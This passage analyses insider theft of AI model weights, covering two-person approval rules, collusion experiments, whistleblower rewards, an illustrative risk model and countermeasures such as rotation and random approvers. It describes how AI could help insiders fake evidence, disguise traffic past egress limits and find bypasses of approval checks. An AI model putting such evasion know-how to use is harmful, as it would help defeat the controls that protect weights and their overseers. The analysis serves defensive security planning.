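Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested a two-person rule, which businesses call the four-eyes principle, directly in a bribery game. A briber could send money to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favour. Returning the favour cost the official a little and cost the public more than the briber and official gained. In some versions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed, the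 honest option took effect.

Each official therefore had a veto, yet corrupt deals succeeded 47 per cent of the time with two officials, compared with 25 per cent with one. The figure was 42 per cent when the two had to split the bribe. If two officials had each gone through with a deal 25 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would have agreed only about 6 per cent of the time. Schikora attributes the higher rate to pairs being better at working out which choices would earn them most over ten rounds with the same briber.

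The result is less damaging to two-person rules than it looks. A deal counted as failed if an official took the bribe and then did nothing, so part of the increase may have come from pairs keeping their promises to the briber rather than from honest officials turning corrupt. The game also had no investigators. Other evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student paper (Horten 2018), describes three experiments on the principle, two of which found more corruption and one less. Still, Schikora's game shows that a veto offers little protection if the two people who hold it influence each other.

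### Accomplices in real cases

Accomplices are common in workplace fraud. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which 51.4 per cent of internal frauds involved more than one perpetrator. They also cite a 2016 study by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 62 per cent of 750 fraudsters had colluded. Those who colluded tended to be more senior and to have worked at the company longer than those who acted alone.

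These figures don't measure the chance that two employees will collude, because they cover only discovered frauds, and an accomplice may be a supplier or a customer. A working two-person rule would also raise the share of frauds that involve accomplices, because it stops people who act alone but not those who conspire. If a company had ten frauds a year, five of them by pairs, and a new rule stopped four of the five lone frauds, that share would rise from 50 to 83 per cent even though the total fell from ten to six.

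Nuclear facilities have had far fewer cases. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017), insiders carried out or helped with nearly all the nuclear thefts and acts of sabotage whose circumstances are known. That count doesn't separate lone insiders from pairs. In one of the cases, someone at the Doel-4 power plant in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricant in 2014 and shut the plant for months. Three years later, investigators still hadn't identified the person, which suggests that facilities can't rely on the threat of investigation to deter insiders.

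### Paying people to report an approach

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, analyses how to stop a supervisor from colluding with the person he supervises. In the model, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker would like to hide. He can't forge proof, but he can suppress it, so the worker may bribe him to stay quiet. To prevent this, the employer has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to have it suppressed.

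An AI company could reward any employee who reports an attempt to recruit them. Suppose an engineer offers her approver $5 million to collude. The bribe is worth less to him than $5 million in legal money, because he would have to hide it and could go to prison. If he values it at half as much, a reward of slightly more than $2.5 million would make reporting her the better choice for him. The company would pay only when someone reported a real attempt, and the engineer would know that any colleague she approached had a reason to report her.

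The scheme depends on Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge the proof. An employee could use an AI model to fake convincing messages, or a recording in a colleague's voice, and claim the reward for reporting a plot that never existed. The company would have to verify each report, for instance by having the employee continue the conversation while investigators listened. A reward is also little help to an approver who is being threatened and needs protection for his family.

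An approver who has already done the engineer an improper favour may stay silent because reporting her would expose him too. Leib suggests in *Scientific American* that organisations should forgive whistleblowers their part in the wrongdoing so that they come forward sooner. A company guarding model weights could limit this amnesty to people who report while it can still stop the copying, which would give each conspirator a reason to confess first.

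### What AI changes for a pair

AI doesn't help a colluding pair at the approval step, because both approvals are genuine. The pair still has to avoid attracting attention, get the checkpoint past the egress limit and survive any investigation, and AI can help with some of this.

When an alarm goes off, a security team will probably ask the approver whether the engineer's access was legitimate. An approver who is her accomplice will vouch for her, and the team loses what would otherwise be its best witness against her. The two can also use an AI model to produce test results and tickets that support their accounts. Investigators therefore need to check the story against records that neither person could have written or altered. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2020 guide to insider threats at nuclear facilities goes further and recommends planning incident response on the assumption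 that one of the responders could be an adversary.

An egress limit constrains two people as much as one. AI can help them shrink the checkpoint or disguise the traffic, but at 100 kilobytes per second even a 250-gigabyte copy takes 29 days. Collusion threatens the limit more if one of them can raise it or runs the system that monitors outgoing traffic. An AI company should not give either job to anyone who can request or approve access to weights.

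AI does much less to reduce the risk that one conspirator will talk. Both know what happened, and prosecutors can offer a shorter sentence to whoever confesses first. If they planned the theft with an AI service, its provider may also have a record of what they asked, although a model running on their own computer would leave no such record.

AI might also help the engineer find a partner. It could search years of workplace messages for colleagues who are in debt, angry with their managers or careless about rules. Andrighetto and colleagues' result suggests that better information about possible partners would make joint cheating more successful. But willing colleagues are probably so rare that even a good search would mostly flag unwilling people. Suppose one colleague in 1,000 is willing, and the search identifies 90 per cent of willing people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.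 Fewer than 2 per cent of the people it flags would be willing, and any of the others might report her. The company faces the same problem if it uses AI to look for potential thieves, but its mistakes do it less harm.

An outside recruiter has more to gain from AI. A foreign intelligence service could use it to write to hundreds of employees, posing as headhunters, researchers or journalists, and pursue only those who reply. Its officers are abroad, so they risk little if an employee reports them to the security team. They could recruit the engineer and the approver separately and introduce them afterwards, so neither would have to risk asking a colleague. A company that learns of one such approach should assume that other employees have been approached too.

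AI help most clearly reduces the skill that the insiders themselves need. The IAEA's guide recommends barriers that force an insider to use sophisticated tools and skills, which they may have to bring in or learn elsewhere. Learning takes time and may leave traces, and recruiting an expert adds someone else who may talk. An AI model can now supply much of that expertise. For computers, the guide already advised emphasising prevention and detection over delay, because an insider with privileged access can reach several systems remotely at once.

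AI can therefore replace an accomplice needed for his skill, but not one needed for his approval. A theft that once took an engineer, her approver and a storage specialist may now take only the engineer and her approver, or the engineer alone if she can find a way to bypass the approval requirement.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these changes fit together. Let *n* be the number of people with access and *p* the chance that each is willing to steal the weights in a given year. A willing person acting alone has a chance *a* of deceiving an approver and a chance *b* of finding and using a bypass. Any two willing people can satisfy the rule together. Whoever gets access then has a chance *s* of getting past the remaining controls:

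$$\text{risk} = s \times \left[np(a+b) + \frac{n(n-1)p^2}{2}\right]$$

The first term in the bracket counts lone insiders who defeat the rule, and the second counts willing pairs. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, and if people's choices are independent, both members of a pair are willing with probability *p*².

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 100 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing. Suppose also that, without AI, a lone insider has a 0.02 chance of deceiving an approver and a 0.01 chance of bypassing the rule. Lone insiders then contribute 0.003 and pairs 0.005, for a total of about 0.008. If anyone could act alone, the total would be 0.1, so the rule cuts the risk by about 92 per cent.

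Now suppose AI raises the chance of deception to 0.1 and the chance of a bypass to 0.3. Evidence from code review, impersonation and tests of AI hacking makes such increases plausible but doesn't establish these figures. Lone insiders now contribute 0.04 and pairs still contribute 0.005, so the bracket rises to 0.045. The rule still cuts the risk by more than half, but it now stops only 60 per cent of lone insiders, down from 97 per cent.

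In this model, AI makes collusion a smaller part of the problem. Pairs account for about 62 per cent of the bracket before AI and 11 per cent afterwards. A thief who has a good chance of succeeding alone has little reason to risk asking a colleague. Helping insiders find partners wouldn't change this result, because the pair term already assumes that any two willing people find each other. AI could raise that term only by making more people willing.

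The remaining controls matter as much as everything in the bracket. If their chance of failure, *s*, is 0.5, the overall risk rises from 0.004 to 0.022 as AI improves. Cutting *s* to 0.1 would lower it to 0.0045. But the model uses the same *s* for pairs and lone insiders, which probably understates the risk from pairs, since two insiders can vouch for each other and may control more systems between them.

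### When willingness isn't independent

The pair term is small only because the model treats each person's willingness as independent, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. In the dice games that Leib and colleagues analysed, 18 per cent of first players and 33 per cent of second players lied as much as they could in every round. If partners had behaved independently, about 6 per cent of pairs would have consisted of two such players, but 12 per cent did. Some players could choose their partners, which may explain part of the difference, but people probably also followed their partner's example. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, where the researchers paired the players, all five first players who reported a six every time had partners who reported a match every time. Only a third of the other first players had such partners.

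The risk is higher if a would-be thief can persuade an honest colleague to help. If willingness is independent, the pair term of 0.005 amounts to giving each willing insider about a 5 per cent chance of having an accomplice. If half of the willing insiders could recruit one, the pair term would rise to 0.05, half the risk with no two-person rule.

A shared cause can be even worse. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 nobody at the company is willing to steal the weights, but in the remaining year a bitter dispute over how the company uses its models gives each person a one in ten chance of being willing. Each person's average chance in any year is still 1 in 1,000. But in the bad year about ten of the 100 people are willing, so there are almost certainly at least two. The company therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of having a willing pair in any year, roughly the same as its chance of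 having a single willing thief. The two-person rule then provides almost no protection, even without AI. The cheating scandal at Malmstrom shows that people who have all passed the same screening can commit misconduct together.

### Adding, moving and removing people

Companies can respond by requiring more approvers, choosing them differently or giving fewer people access. The table applies several changes to the illustrative model, using the higher chances of deception and bypass that AI might bring.

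| Arrangement | Bracket, before multiplying by *s* |
|---|---|
| Two-person rule, 100 people with access | 0.045 |
| Third person added, approvers judge independently | 0.032 |
| Third person added, both approvers believe the same lie | 0.041 |
| Two-person rule, chance of a bypass cut from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Two-person rule, 50 people with access | 0.021 |
| Two-person rule, 20 people with access | 0.008 |

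Requiring a third person makes pure collusion much harder. The chance that three people are all independently willing is about 0.00016, a thirtieth of the chance for two. But a third person doesn't prevent bypasses, which make up most of the remaining risk, so the company would gain more by making bypasses harder to find. The third person may also be easier to win over than this calculation suggests. Leib and colleagues found no significant difference in lying between groups of two and three, although nobody in those groups had to recruit the third member.

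Larger quorums also take longer. If each approver has an 80 per cent chance of answering within an hour, a request that needs two named approvers has a 64 per cent chance of getting both answers in that time. Asking five people and accepting the first two replies would raise the chance to 99 per cent, but it would be a mistake for exports of weights, because accomplices who are expecting the request will answer first.

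Assigning approvers at random requires no extra people. If the engineer has one accomplice among 20 approvers, and her story fools honest approvers one time in ten, her chance of approval is about 14.5 per cent. Otherwise, an honest colleague refuses the request and may report it. This works only if she has to submit the whole request before she learns who will judge it, and if the security team reviews any request she withdraws. If she can change a request after learning who the approver is, she can file a harmless one every week until she draws her accomplice, with a 93 per cent chance of doing so within a year.

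A randomly assigned approver may be asleep, busy or unfamiliar with the work. A company can limit the draw to people who are on duty and understand the system, but a smaller pool makes an insider's accomplice more likely to be chosen. Random assignment also makes it easier to notice when the same two people are paired too often. With 50 engineers, 20 approvers and 100 requests a week, each engineer would get each approver about five times a year, so the company would have reason to ask why a pair had been matched 40 times.

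Rotation means periodically changing who works with whom. The IAEA says the two-person rule works only if the pair don't become complacent, for example through long friendship, and tells managers to rotate teams whenever possible. NIST makes a similar suggestion for computer approvals. In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Klaus Abbink found that bribery fell significantly when officials and bribers changed partners each round. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that people trust leaders who check less, and that cheating together builds trust. An approver who never questions his team's requests may therefore be popular with them, and may find it harder to start questioning them the longer he stays.

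Rotation has a drawback that these experiments didn't test. An engineer who works with a new approver every month gets to know many more possible accomplices than one who keeps the same approver for years. Each new approver also needs time to learn what a normal request looks like. A company can avoid some of this by rotating approvers among a few related teams and moving them one at a time.

Random assignment and rotation don't remove the loyalties and grievances that staff at the same company share. Having another organisation hold one of the key shares needed to decrypt the weights helps, because that organisation's staff are unlikely to be affected by a dispute inside the company and have no manager in common with the engineer. This can also make some bypasses harder, though not for checkpoints that are still readable during training. The outside staff also need screening, because they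 are new potential insiders.

An outsider adds the most delay. If each of the 100 weekly requests had to wait half a working day, and the engineers could do nothing else in the meantime, the 50 engineers would lose 50 of their 250 working days each week. The outside holder should therefore approve only rare acts, such as exporting weights or changing the list of software that may receive the key. The company also needs a way to continue if the outsider is unreachable. It could give shares to two outside organisations and require only one of them to approve, but a thief could then seek an accomplice in either organisation.

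Reducing the number of people with access does more than any other change in the table. Halving that number leaves half as many potential lone thieves and cuts the number of possible pairs by about three quarters. Reducing it from 100 to 20 returns the bracket to where it was before AI. This is also the only change that can make requests quicker, if the people who lose access can do their work through tools that never expose the weights.

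The benefit is smaller if the other 80 employees can still look for a bypass. Losing permission to request weights doesn't stop someone from asking an AI model to search the company's code for another way in. If those 80 were as likely to succeed as before, the bracket would fall only to 0.032. The company would also have to remove their access to the surrounding systems. A group of 20 who work together every day will know one another well, so the company would rely more heavily on each of them to report a friend.
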